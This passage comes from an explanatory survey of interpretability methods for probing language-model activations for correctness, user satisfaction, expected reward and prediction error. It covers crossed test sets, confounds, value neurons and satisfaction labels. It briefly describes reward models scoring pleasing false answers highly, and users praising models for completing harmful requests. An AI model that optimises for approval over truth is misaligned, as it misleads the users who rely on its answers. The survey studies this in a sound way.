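| 6 | 16:20 | Arrives 16:15, catches it (hedged) | Low | High | Low |
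| 7 | 16:30 | Arrives 16:35, misses it (confident) | Low | Low | High |
| 8 | 16:30 | Arrives 16:35, misses it (hedged) | Low | Low | Low |

The user doesn't notice the arithmetic errors, so the news about the bus determines their mood. The false answer in cell 5 pleases the user and gets a high score from the reward model, while the true answer in cell 4 displeases the user and gets a low score.

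A feature's dependence on correctness can be measured as its average reading in cells 1 to 4 minus its average in cells 5 to 8. The same subtraction works for satisfaction, using cells 1, 2, 5 and 6 against the rest, and for reward, using the odd-numbered cells against the even-numbered ones. Lu uses the same arithmetic on a four-cell grid that crosses correctness with the model's judgement of its own answer.

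Inspecting the individual cells also helps, because different features can give the same result in this calculation. A feature that is active only in cell 1, when everything goes well, appears to depend equally on all three quantities, as does a feature that adds them together. But the additive feature would still be fairly high in cell 2, where the first would be inactive.

The bus scenario has its own confounds. Good news always pleases this user, so satisfaction is indistinguishable from the valence of the reply. Adding users who would be glad to miss the bus fixes that. If hedging is the only thing that lowers the score, a hedging feature will look like a reward feature. The researcher should therefore lower some scores in other ways, perhaps with poor formatting or padding, and run the reward model on every reply instead of assuming the scores. The reward model may well give the replies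 with wrong arithmetic a lower score, in which case cells 5 and 7 need harder questions.

The examples should also come from more than one scenario, or a probe could learn that "16:25" is the right thing to write. Lu samples eight answers per question and keeps only questions with at least one right and one wrong answer. The model itself writes both the right and wrong answers to the same questions, so a probe can't succeed just by detecting which questions are hard.

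Mixing sources can also mislead a probe. If the right and wrong answers came from maths benchmarks and the pleased and displeased users from chat logs, the probe might detect the format rather than correctness or satisfaction. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) varied the purpose and format of prompts independently to address a similar problem with probes for whether a model is being tested.

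### Why accuracy on ordinary chats proves little

An example with invented numbers shows what can go wrong without such a test set. Suppose correctness, satisfaction and reward nearly always agree in 1,200 ordinary chats, with 540 in cell 1, 540 in cell 8 and 20 in each of the other six. Of four hypothetical probes, three each respond perfectly to a single quantity, and the fourth weights all three equally, so it follows the majority.

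| What the probe responds to (invented example) | Ordinary chats: accuracy for correctness / satisfaction / reward | Equal numbers in all eight cells |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 100% / 93% / 93% | 100% / 50% / 50% |
| Satisfaction only | 93% / 100% / 93% | 50% / 100% / 50% |
| Reward only | 93% / 93% / 100% | 50% / 50% / 100% |
| All three equally | 97% / 97% / 97% | 75% / 75% / 75% |

A probe trained on ordinary chats to predict satisfaction could easily end up like the one in the last row. If the activations contain a noisy trace of each quantity, averaging the traces cancels some of the noise, and little accuracy is lost because the quantities rarely differ. A researcher who saw 97% accuracy might report finding a satisfaction feature. But the probe predicts correctness and reward equally well, so its accuracy doesn't show that it has isolated satisfaction. Even the single-quantity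 probes differ by only seven points on ordinary chats, a gap that noisy labels could hide.

Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, gives a proof of the general point. Let T be the property of interest and N a nuisance property that often goes with it, each either 0 or 1. Compare two scores:

s₁ = T and s₂ = T + αN, with 0 < α < 1

Under s₂, every example with T = 1 scores at least 1, and every example with T = 0 scores at most α, which is below 1. Both scores therefore have an AUROC (the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one) of 1. But s₂ changes whenever N does, even if T stays the same.

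Real probes can also pick up a quantity that correlates with the one they were trained to detect. Klein trained probes for whether restaurant reviews praised the service, using data in which opinions of the food and the service agreed 90% of the time. Editors then changed only the opinion of the food. For the Qwen2.5-7B probes statistically tied for the best accuracy, this edit moved the "service" score by 54% to 83% of the gap between good and bad service.

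The training data caused much of this. In shopping reviews, words like "I" and "my" are unrelated to whether the writer is happy. When Klein selected training reviews in which these words correlated with sentiment, the probes for negative sentiment began responding to "I" and "my". Training on data without the correlation mostly removed the systematic effect, though some of it remained in the restaurant probes. Researchers looking for a satisfaction feature should therefore train on the crossed conversations as well as test on them, using separate conversations for each.

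Klein warns that testing only on conversations where two quantities disagree saves effort but can also mislead. If correct answers always displease the user in the test set, a feature for *displeasure* will rank correct answers above wrong ones every time. Lu's conflict cases are still useful for choosing between two specific explanations. They showed, for instance, that directions fitted to correctness often followed the model's own judgement instead. But a general claim about what a feature tracks needs to be tested in all eight cells.

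### Three claims that need separate evidence

"The model represents user satisfaction" could mean that some feature tracks satisfaction, that the feature influences what the model writes, or that reward training produced or changed it. Evidence for one of these claims doesn't establish the others.

The eight-cell test set and edits like Klein's, which change only one property of a text, can show what a score tracks in the text. Neither changes the model, so, as Klein notes, they can't show what it computes with the score.

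To find out whether a feature affects behaviour, researchers have to intervene by steering or ablating it. In *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for sparse autoencoder features that were more active on confident wrong answers than on confident right ones. When they zeroed 137 of these features one at a time in Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy changed by an average of 0.03 percentage points. Knowing that the features tracked errors therefore gave little indication of whether the model used them, though they could still matter on other tasks.

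Testing the claim about reward training requires comparing versions of the model from immediately before and after reinforcement learning. If the base model were compared with the finished chat model instead, any difference in the feature could also come from fine-tuning on example replies. A stronger experiment would train copies of one model on different rewards, say one on correctness and another on users' approval, and check whether the feature comes to track the reward each copy received.

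Training could also put an existing feature to a new use. *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* presents evidence that reward training recruits the base model's existing estimate of how well the system is doing relative to its goals. If so, researchers who check only whether the feature is present before and after training would miss the change. They would also need to test whether training changes which events the feature responds to or which behaviour it affects.

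### Where in the conversation to look

The choice of token partly determines which quantity a probe can find. Before the reply begins, there is no answer to evaluate, so anything that predicts correctness is a forecast. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) trained probes to find such a forecast in activations from after the question but before any of the answer.

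Such a forecast may reflect only how difficult the question looks. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), prompt length alone predicted, with an AUROC of 0.657, whether the model's program would pass its tests. The researchers therefore also removed the part of each activation that prompt length could predict and retrained the probe on the remainder. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) adds a second baseline that uses only the words in the prompt.

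Moving the probe by a few tokens can change its readings substantially. Sofroniew and colleagues compared emotion readings at the end of a user's message with readings at the colon after "Assistant", just before the reply. In one example, the user complains that the last response was useless, and Claude answers calmly. Across eight prompts like this, the two sets of readings correlated at only 0.11. Readings at the colon predicted the emotional tone of the reply much better (0.87, against 0.59 for the user's last token). Eight prompts is a small sample, but the results suggest that a "satisfaction" probe at the colon might be detecting the tone of the planned reply.

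The same study found one set of directions for the current speaker's emotions and another, nearly orthogonal set for the other speaker's. A probe trained on users' messages could therefore track the user's emotions in those messages but the assistant's in its replies. To follow the user's satisfaction through a whole conversation, researchers would probably need at least two probes, or one trained on both user and assistant turns.

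Value and prediction error are most informative during the reply, because that is when the chance of success changes. Averaging the activations over the whole reply would hide where a mistake occurred. By the last token, value has become the score, and a closing phrase such as "I hope this helps" may influence a probe that reads only that token.

Satisfaction is easier to detect after the user responds, but detecting it then doesn't show that the model predicted it. Even a program that counted positive words could classify "Thanks, that fixed it!" A feature that appears only at this point may detect the user's satisfaction without having anticipated it. If the grader scores each reply as soon as it ends, the feature can't be a forecast of the score either, because the user's thanks comes after the scoring.

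The activations of an ordinary chat model at any token depend only on that token and earlier ones. A probe reading the last token of the reply therefore has no access to the user's response, so if it predicts that response, the feature carries information about it in advance. The probe should also do better than a text classifier given the same conversation up to that point. A reply that opens with "Sorry, I can't help with that" often precedes an annoyed message, and a probe could predict the annoyance by detecting the apology, even if the model has no internal estimate of success.

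The thanks can still help distinguish the candidates if the researcher also knows how much reward the model expected. Suppose a thank-you always means a final reward of 1. If the value was 0.9 beforehand, the thanks should produce a prediction error of 0.1, and if it was 0.2, an error of 0.8. A value feature would end up at 1 in both cases. A feature for the valence of the text would respond similarly to the same words, however surprising they were.

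## Probing for expected success

Most evidence that models carry an estimate of success comes from maths and coding, because a program can check repeated continuations in these tasks, which lets researchers label value without human judgments. This evidence relies on *value probes*, which predict the label from the model's activations.

### Training a value probe

The procedure has five steps:

1. Split the questions into a training set and a test set, keeping all replies to a question on the same side.
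2. Have the model answer each question, once or several times, and record the final reward of every reply.
3. Run the replies through the model again and save its activations, usually from one layer.
4. Fit a small predictor that turns activations into an expected reward.
5. Freeze the predictor and test it on the held-out questions, then on a kind of task that was absent from training.

Regression is the simplest way to do the fourth step. For a forecast made before the reply begins, the target is the average reward over several replies to the question. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* uses 50 replies per question for small models and 5 for GPT-OSS-20B, which takes more compute to run. If a model's true success rate on a question is 0.6, an average over 5 replies is typically off by 0.22, and an average over 50 by 0.07. To train a probe on points inside a reply, the researcher can label every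 token with the reply's final reward.

*Temporal-difference (TD) learning* trains each of the probe's readings to match the next reading, and only the last one to match the reward. Xu and colleagues use this error:

δ_t = γ V(s_(t+1)) − V(s_t) before the last token

δ_T = r − V(s_T) at the last token

V(s_t) is the probe's reading at token t and r is the final reward. The discount γ is 0.99999, which takes only 1% off a reward 1,000 tokens away. Training lowers the sum of the squared errors.

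In the reply that drops a minus sign, the probe might read 0.6 at the start and 0.1 after the mistake, and the answer then scores 0. Regression would pull both readings towards 0, while TD learning would pull the second towards 0 but the first only towards 0.1. With enough replies to the same question, the starting reading should settle at 0.6 under both methods, because successful replies pull it back up. TD targets are usually less noisy, since a reading of 0.1 already averages over the ways a damaged reply can end, but an error in a later reading spreads to the earlier ones. Xu and colleagues report that TD learning has advantages over training on the final reward alone.

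Most of these studies score a probe by its AUC (area under the curve, also called AUROC). Suppose a probe gives three correct replies readings of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two wrong replies readings of 0.6 and 0.2. The correct reply has the higher reading in five of the six possible pairs of a correct and a wrong reply, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 on average.

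AUC depends only on how the probe's readings are ranked, so halving every reading would leave it at 0.83, though the readings would then be far too low as probabilities. Easy tasks also don't inflate AUC the way they inflate accuracy. If a model gets 95% of questions right, a probe that always predicts success is 95% accurate, but its AUC is 0.5.

### Value neurons

Xu and colleagues mostly studied versions of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 that had already gone through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Their probe is a small neural network with one hidden layer that takes activations from a single layer of the model as input. They trained it on every token of the model's replies but tested its forecasts at the end of the question, before the model replied.

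Xu and colleagues then tested how many activations the probe needs. For each activation, they added up the sizes of the probe's weights on it. They removed the activations with the smallest totals, left the other weights unchanged and measured the AUC again. On GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH500 (500 harder problems), the AUC stayed roughly level or sometimes rose slightly, even when only about 1% of the activations were left. They call the remaining activations *value neurons*.

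The AUC also held up under pruning in Llama, Phi and Gemma models, in several layers, and on science questions, coding problems and instructions that a program can check. Xu and colleagues tested no model with more than 32 billion parameters.

A flat curve shows that a few neurons are enough for the probe, but the other 99% may still carry the information. Similarly, discarding nine of ten thermometers in the same room loses almost no information, even though all ten measure the temperature. To show that the information is concentrated in those few neurons, a researcher would need to train a new probe on the discarded neurons and find that it fails.

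Many of the same value neurons appear from task to task. Xu and colleagues measured the overlap between two sets of neurons by dividing the number they share by the number that appear in either. For the top 1% of neurons in one layer of the 14-billion-parameter model, the overlap between GSM8K and ARC, a set of science exam questions, exceeded 0.6, compared with 0.005 expected by chance.

They also compared the base model Qwen-2.5-7B with two models that different teams had made from it by reinforcement learning. The overlaps with the base model were 0.28 and 0.29. A layer of this model has 3,584 activations, so the top 1% is about 36 neurons, and an overlap of 0.28 means that the two sets share about 16. One explanation is that much of what these neurons carry was in place before reward training, as we would expect from the argument about text prediction. Another is that the probe tends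 to favour neurons with unusual activations, and training leaves those neurons where they were. In that case, the sets would overlap even if the neurons had little to do with value.

### How much the question gives away

A forecast may reflect only how hard the question looks, so simple baselines matter here too. Xu and colleagues compared their value neurons with four other predictors on four models and two benchmarks:

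| Predictor | Average AUC | Qwen3.5-0.8B on MATH500 | Qwen3.5-0.8B on ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value neurons | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Question length | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Linear probe on all activations | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Confidence the model states | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Probability of the first token | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.50 |

Value neurons have the highest average score, but question length averages within 0.05 of them and scores higher on both benchmarks for Qwen3.5-0.8B. Question length also scores higher on average than the linear probe, even though the probe uses every activation.

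The gap is small given how the study measured it. One fifth of MATH500 is 100 questions, and an AUC near 0.7 from 100 questions has a standard error of about 0.05. The value-neuron figures also come from the best of 15 pruning levels. If that level was chosen on the same questions used to report the result, the figures are a little too high, while the question-length figure involved no such choice.

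Another reason for caution is that the table averages over layers 2 to 4, near the start of the network. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that their probes for upcoming correctness did poorly in early layers and levelled off around the middle. A forecast already available at layer 2 seems more likely to be based on simple properties of the question than on an estimate of whether the model can solve it.

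Other studies found bigger advantages for probes. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, a linear probe on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 0.84 across three maths benchmarks, compared with 0.64 for a classifier using the question's words and 0.61 for length. But for one model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, length again scored higher than the probe, 0.73 to 0.68.

The same study distinguished what is hard for people from what is hard for the model, using competition problems with difficulty ratings based on school students' results. Before the model began its reply, probes predicted the human ratings well (rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87) and the model's own success rate less well (0.40 to 0.64).

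Forecasts also got worse as models reasoned for longer. When GPT-OSS-20B moved from low to high reasoning effort, its accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, while the linear probe's AUC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. This may be because success then depends more on reasoning the model hasn't yet written when the probe is applied. A more flexible probe recovered part of the loss, reaching an AUC of 0.76.

Two papers from November 2026 used stronger baselines and found that activations added little to them. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), activations improved the prediction of correctness by 2.4 percentage points over the best of four baselines built from the prompt. The paper's question categories had success rates of 62.2%, 33.3% and 19.5%, so the category alone was already very informative about correctness. Among obscure questions, the activations did 2.5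 points worse than the baseline. The paper's explanation, which is plausible, is that activations must carry the model's decision to refuse but need not represent correctness, which depends on how the answer relates to the world.

*Confidence Without Cause* (2026) trained a probe for a related property, whether a model would be sensitive to shortcuts in physics problems. The probe beat a word-based classifier by 0.11. It beat a predictor fitted to the entropy of the model's output by only 0.033 (95% interval −0.074 to 0.141), where entropy measures how spread out the model's probabilities are. The activations would have looked far more informative if the study had compared the probe only with the word-based classifier.

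### Two replies to the same question

A probe that had learned only how difficult a question is would score 50% at telling a right reply from a wrong reply to the same question, so difficulty cannot explain a higher score.

Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, probed for expected success in a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its layers four times for each token. The tasks were logic puzzles whose answers were True, False or Unknown. The probe read the activations over the first 48 tokens of reasoning, and Kirin excluded replies that had already stated an answer by then.

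Across questions, the probe reached an AUC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probability of the tokens the model wrote. On a further 1,164 questions, that probability combined with simple facts about the question did about as well as the activations. These results could reflect only how difficult each question was. But in 73 pairs of replies to the same question, where difficulty was the same, the probe scored the correct reply higher 74% of the time.

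This is some of the best evidence that a model's activations reflect how a particular attempt is going, but it is still limited. It comes from one author, one small model of an unusual design and one type of puzzle, and the same test was inconclusive on GSM8K and on a second version of the model. A separate language model that Kirin trained to read the same 48 tokens did about as well as the probe, which means much of the information is in the text itself.

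### Prediction error and the "dopamine" neurons

Neuroscientists have found that dopamine neurons in animals fire more when a reward is better than expected and less when it is worse. Xu and colleagues looked for a counterpart in language models. They estimated the value at each paragraph break from repeated continuations, then trained a probe to predict the change from one break to the next, keeping only changes larger than 0.3. The same pruning procedure again left a small set of neurons that did as well as the full layer, which they named *dopamine neurons*.

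The main example is neuron 1,517 in layer 5 of the 14-billion-parameter model. On a problem that the model was unlikely to solve but did, the neuron's activation peaked when the model found the key steps. On a problem where the model started well but then made a mistake, the activation dipped at the mistake. The same neuron also appeared in the results for a second maths dataset.

These are selected cases, and the overall relationship is weaker. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the rank correlation between the probe's predictions and the estimated changes averaged 0.28 across layers. With other cut-offs, between 0.1 and 0.4, the correlation ranged from 0.15 to 0.27.

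Even a weak signal can improve accuracy. Xu and colleagues had models write four candidate versions of each paragraph and kept the one with the highest dopamine probe reading. Average accuracy on MATH500 across three models was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% when choosing at random and 67.3% when choosing by the model's own estimate of how likely each candidate was to be right. A probe trained on MATH500 also raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on GSM8K from 90.7% to 94.4%. Since an outside program does the choosing, these gains don't show that a model uses the signal when it writes normally.

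Xu and colleagues also report that zeroing the top 20% of value neurons in earlier layers changed the peaks and troughs of neuron 1,517, while zeroing a random 20% mostly did not. They take this as a sign that value neurons are linked to neurons like 1,517. This is weak evidence, because zeroing just 1% of the value neurons severely impairs the model's performance at maths, and damage on that scale would probably disturb many later neurons.

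*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2024) had earlier reported a similar finding without any reward training. Llama 3 70B played a small game described in its prompt. It chose Left or Right to enter one of two states, then chose again, and only the second choice earned points. Over 30 rounds, with random moves in the first seven, the model often learned the best sequence. A version with 8 billion parameters did no better than chance.

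Q-learning is a standard algorithm that keeps an expected reward for every choice and corrects it by the prediction error. It fitted Llama's choices better than a short-sighted version that counts only immediate points. Demircan and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on every layer and compared the features with the quantities Q-learning would compute at each step. Some features tracked expected reward. The feature closest to the prediction error, in the 34th layer, correlated with it at 0.58. It jumped when Llama received unexpected points. It also jumped when a choice led to an unexpected state, which a feature that only registered points would not do.

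Setting that feature to zero made Llama play worse and less like Q-learning. Zeroing the feature with the lowest correlation in the same layer did not make Llama's play less like Q-learning. In a second task, Llama predicted the moves of a Q-learning program on a grid. Zeroing four such features lowered its accuracy far more than zeroing four unrelated ones.

As Demircan and colleagues stress, Llama had learned only to predict text, so features resembling value and prediction error don't require training on reward. The reward in these games also appeared as a number in Llama's prompt, unlike a chat model's training reward. Tracking points in a game is different from estimating the score a grader will give, and easier.

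### Zeroing the value neurons

Xu and colleagues also set the top 1% of value neurons to zero, one layer at a time, while the 7-billion-parameter model wrote its solutions to MATH500. Accuracy fell from 75.2% to 37.0% for layer 2, 13.6% for layer 3, 29.4% for layer 4 and 1.2% for layer 5. Zeroing a random 1% of neurons in the same layers left accuracy between 73.4% and 77.0%. Factual recall remained mostly intact without the value neurons, which suggests that the drop in accuracy was not just because the model had stopped producing sensible text.

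The obvious worry is that the value neurons are just important for other reasons. Transformers contain a few activations that are enormously larger than the rest, and setting a large number to zero changes the computation more than setting a small one to zero. A random 1% would mostly miss them. An appendix to the paper compares the value neurons in layer 2 with four known kinds of outlier:

| What is zeroed in layer 2 | MATH500 | GSM8K | ARC |
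|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.2% | 93.0% | 82.2% |
| Massive activations (extremely large values) | 76.0% | 91.6% | 83.0% |
| Super weights (single weights with outsized effects) | 74.6% | 91.2% | 80.4% |
| Rogue dimensions (neurons that dominate measures of similarity) | 65.8% | 81.6% | 79.8% |
| Attention sinks (tokens that draw a large share of attention) | 73.2% | 93.0% | 81.6% |
| Value neurons | 37.0% | 52.8% | 66.2% |

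Ablating any of the outliers lowers scores far less than ablating the value neurons, so it is unlikely that the value neuron ablation worked only because it hit the massive activations. Ablating rogue dimensions still lowered scores by 9 to 11 points on the two maths sets, so some neurons that were not selected for value also matter a good deal.

The table doesn't rule out large activations as a confound, because the value neurons' activations could be larger than average without being extreme. A closer control would zero the same number of other neurons with similar typical activations. Xu and colleagues call their ablations preliminary and leave this possible confound for future work. They also leave open whether the probe would pick the same neurons if the model's replies were resampled. They credit Nell Watson, who carried out an independent, pre-registered replication, with improving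 their understanding of the results.

Even with perfect controls, the drop in accuracy would show only that the model needs these neurons for maths, not that it needs the value estimate in them, since one neuron can carry several kinds of information. If the model used the estimate to decide when to start over, for example, zeroing the neurons would probably change how often it starts over before it destroyed nearly every solution. An accuracy of 1.2% looks more like general damage to the model's reasoning.

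### Solutions that only look finished

Probing after the reply has begun introduces another confound. High-reward replies usually reach an answer, while many low-reward replies ramble or hit the length limit. A probe can use these differences to separate the two without detecting whether the reasoning is sound.

Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, where they used reward to pick the training data for a sparse autoencoder. They kept 1,000 solutions from GRPO training that scored at least 2 and 1,000 that scored at most 0.5, where rewards ranged from −1 to 3. They then trained a dictionary of 16,384 features on Llama-3.1-8B's activations for these texts.

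The silhouette score was used to measure how well the features separated good from bad solutions. It is near 1 when each example lies much closer to its own group than to the other, and near 0 when the groups are mixed. The score was 0.005 with all the features, and 0.79 on a two-dimensional map made from only the features that individually distinguished the groups.

The good and bad solutions also differed in simpler ways, which makes that figure less striking. The typical good solution had 1,211 words and the typical bad one 453. Of the good solutions, 99% put a final answer in a box, compared with 69% of the bad ones. All the good solutions closed their reasoning section, while 17% of the bad ones did not. These three cues alone gave an AUC of 0.70, with a large spread of 0.20. A classifier based only on words and short phrases reached 0.83 in cross-validation and 0.75 on held-out texts.

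Nagilla and colleagues then tried a dictionary that other researchers had trained on ordinary text, without any reward. It did not separate the groups, with a silhouette of 0.012 using all features and 0.02 using the 50 that differed most between good and bad solutions. They conclude that the 0.79 came from fitting a dictionary to this particular set and then selecting the features that separated the groups.

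The numbers don't quite support their reading that the difference is *mostly* completeness. The word-based classifier still scored 0.83 after digits and answer formatting were removed from the texts, so the wording differed in other respects as well. The results also come from single runs, and there is no comparison with a dictionary trained in the same way on unfiltered solutions, which would isolate the effect of reward. It is safer to conclude that simple features of the text separate high-reward from low-reward solutions well enough that the dictionary gives no evidence of a feature for good reasoning.

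Unfinished replies can also make the labels wrong. When Kirin limited GSM8K solutions to 224 tokens, 60.6% counted as correct. With 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers that a program could read were correct. Many of the solutions marked wrong at 224 tokens had been cut off, so a probe trained on those labels would have learned to predict long solutions. In the logic puzzles, 56% of replies stated the correct conclusion before the line reserved for the final answer, so a probe applied to the text up to that line might be detecting whether an answer already given is correct instead of predicting whether the model will succeed.

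The main test of the value neurons avoids most of this because it takes place before the model starts its reply, and the model had room for 16,000 tokens. Xu and colleagues also report AUCs mostly above 0.8 at the last token of the reply. These are higher than the AUCs of the forecasts, but by that point the probe can also detect whether the solution looks finished.

### Controls for a value probe

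The following checks cover the failures above.

| Control | What to do | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Predict success from the length of the question, and of the reply so far | The probe does little better |
| Topic and difficulty | Compare right and wrong replies to the same question | The probe ranks them no better than chance |
| Completion | Remove replies that ran out of space, and stop reading before the model states an answer | The AUC falls sharply |
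| Shuffled labels | Swap labels between questions at random and repeat the whole analysis | The AUC on test questions stays above 0.5 |
| Simple text baselines | Train classifiers on words and on text embeddings, then add the activations | The activations add almost nothing |
| New domains | Train on one kind of task and test on another | The probe falls to the level of the baselines |

Labels must be shuffled by question, so that all replies to a question get the same random label. A linear probe with 3,584 inputs and 400 training questions can usually fit any set of labels, even random ones, so its score on the training set is uninformative. If replies to one question appear in both the training and test sets, the probe can also score well on the test set by memorising the question's label. Shuffling by question exposes this leak because the test AUC will rise above 0.5 even though the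 labels are random. Kirin reports that a leak of this kind inflated an earlier paper's results. The run with shuffled labels should also repeat every choice made in the original analysis, such as picking the best layer, to show how high an AUC those choices can produce by chance.

Activations are computed from the text, so a powerful enough text baseline can in principle match any probe. If word counts match the probe, as they did for Nagilla and colleagues, there is little reason to believe the model has an internal estimate of success. If matching the probe takes a separate language model, as in Kirin's experiment, the model under study may still be computing the estimate, but it has no private information about its chances.

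Testing on new domains can reveal differences that don't appear on questions like those used in training. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained probes on trivia questions and compared them with classifiers that used text embeddings from a separate OpenAI model. On other trivia questions, one of the embedding classifiers was slightly better than the probes. But the probes beat the best baseline by 10 to 22 AUC points on questions about people's birth years, and by 5 to 18 on questions about which country a city is in. The embedding classifiers had apparently learned which trivia topics were hard, while the probes had picked up something that carried over to other facts. None of the methods predicted success on GSM8K with any skill, so the probes had not found a general signal of correctness.

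In the corresponding test by Xu and colleagues, value neurons found on MATH500 gave an AUC of 0.692 on GSM8K with Llama-3.1-8B, a modest improvement on the 0.661 from question length. Both datasets consist of maths problems, so this too is transfer between similar tasks.

### From checkable answers to open conversation

Xu and colleagues note that their method needs a reward signal and that they have not tested it on open-ended writing. A reward model's score could replace the answer key, but this introduces problems that don't arise in maths.

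A maths reward of 1 means the same thing for every question, but a reward model can shift its scores by a different constant for each prompt. If it adds 2 points to everything written about gardening, a probe trained on average scores could predict them accurately by detecting that the topic is gardening.

The average reward score of a chat model's replies is fairly predictable from the prompt. Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, sampled 32 replies to each of 4,000 prompts from five chat models and averaged the scores that reward models gave them. They then fitted a linear predictor to an embedding of the prompt from a small, separate network. With one of the reward models, this predictor explained 39% to 49% of the variation in average score for general chat prompts, depending on the chat model, and 19% to 34% for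 maths prompts.

The predictor had no access to the chat models' activations. A value probe for chat that explains 40% of the variation in reward would therefore not be evidence of an internal estimate, even if it did much better than a random direction. Hasanaliyev and colleagues suggest that reward models may use a single scale across prompts, or give refusals low scores whatever the request, but they call both explanations speculative.

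Comparing replies to the same prompt avoids much of this problem, because the constant cancels. A researcher could take 1,000 prompts, have the model write four different openings for each, and continue every opening 32 times. That requires 128,000 scored replies, which is feasible for a small model. The researcher would then test whether the probe ranks the four openings by their average final score more accurately than a text classifier given the same words.

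That design still covers only one reply. In a longer conversation, the value after the model's turn depends on what the user writes next, and researchers can't collect 32 independent continuations of the same conversation from the same person. They would have to simulate the user with another language model, so the probe's target would partly reflect the simulated user's behavior.

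## Probing for user satisfaction

Only the user knows how satisfied they are, so a program can't check satisfaction the way it can check a maths answer. Researchers who train a satisfaction probe instead take their labels from users' ratings, from what users write next, or from a language model's reading of the transcript. Each source produces different labelling errors, and a probe can learn to reproduce those errors as well as to detect satisfaction.

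### Where the labels come from

Asking users is the most direct way to measure their satisfaction. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses 6,474 chatbot replies from Chinese conversations about planning trips, gifts, recipes and courses of study. The 90 users rated each reply themselves, from 1 to 5.

People use rating scales differently. Suppose Ana rates three replies 5, 5 and 4, and Ben rates the same replies 3, 3 and 2. They agree about which is worst, but if a 4 or higher counts as satisfied, Ana is always satisfied and Ben never is. A probe trained on both sets of ratings can reduce its error by detecting who is writing. Subtracting each person's average rating fixes this (both sets become 0.33, 0.33 and −0.67), but if Ben really was less satisfied than Ana, it would hide that difference.

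Users' rating habits account for much of the variation in Wang and colleagues' data. Reusing the score a user gave to a similar past turn predicted their new ratings with a correlation of 0.33. Language-model judges given no information about the user reached at most 0.21, while a judge given notes on the user's past ratings and preferences reached 0.36.

Most users never rate anything, so researchers also look at the user's next message. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) tried signals such as whether the user replied, how long the reply was and how positive it sounded, and called them coarse proxies. A long reply might express enthusiasm or list complaints. *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024) had a language model label the next message. Its instructions count moving on to the next step as positive and lean towards negative for anything that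 sounds neutral, so a flat "I see" would probably be labelled negative.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user message after the first in each of 109 real conversations. Complaints, corrections and rephrased requests were common in later turns, but praise was rare. In larger samples, they also found users praising models for answering requests the models should have refused, and encouraging them to continue with harmful tasks. Such a user may be satisfied with a reply that a safety grader would give a low score.

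Automating the labels adds errors. With Liu and colleagues' best instructions, GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

The third approach has a language model score conversations against a rubric. *Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models* (Lin, Neville and colleagues, 2024) introduced SPUR, which shows a language model conversations labelled for satisfaction and has it identify the patterns that express satisfaction or dissatisfaction. These patterns become the rubric for scoring new conversations. Lin and colleagues found SPUR more accurate than methods based on text embeddings, and its itemised scores are easier to interpret.

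A rubric can capture only what users reveal. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the scores from an evaluator in the style of SPUR had a correlation of only 0.13 with users' own ratings. This slightly understates the evaluator's performance, because it outputs only "satisfied" or "dissatisfied", which the researchers converted to scores of 4 and 3. The evaluator was better than the other generic judges at finding dissatisfied turns.

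People also find it hard to judge user satisfaction from conversations. OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT use used a classifier to detect satisfaction in the user's next message. According to Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a critique of that study, human annotators who labelled interaction quality in 149 conversations had a kappa of only 0.13. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, from 0 for none to 1 for perfect agreement. If two annotators would agree on half the conversations by chance, a kappa of 0.13 means they agreed on about 57%. A probe that matches one annotator's labels much better than other annotators do may have learned that annotator's habits.

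### Signals in the course of the conversation

Some of what annotators miss may lie in how a conversation unfolds. *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs* (Gooding and Grefenstette, 2025) gives the example of a bored user who asks an assistant to chat about what is on television. The assistant gets the episode wrong, apologises twice in similar words and takes too long to answer. The user changes the subject and soon leaves, saying "Thanks for talking to me." A sentiment classifier given only that last message would probably classify the user as happy.

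The TRACE method turns each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then measures how similar the assistant's replies are to each other, how far the topic drifts from the user's goal, how abruptly the topic changes, and how long each side takes to respond. A random forest, a predictor made of many decision trees, estimates satisfaction from these measurements alone.

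Gooding and Grefenstette tested whether TRACE and a language model reading the whole transcript could pick the better-rated conversation from a pair. They had about 2,100 conversations that participants had rated on a five-point scale, and they tested on users who were absent from training. TRACE was right 68.2% of the time and the language model 70.0%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Combining the two methods raised accuracy to 80.2%.

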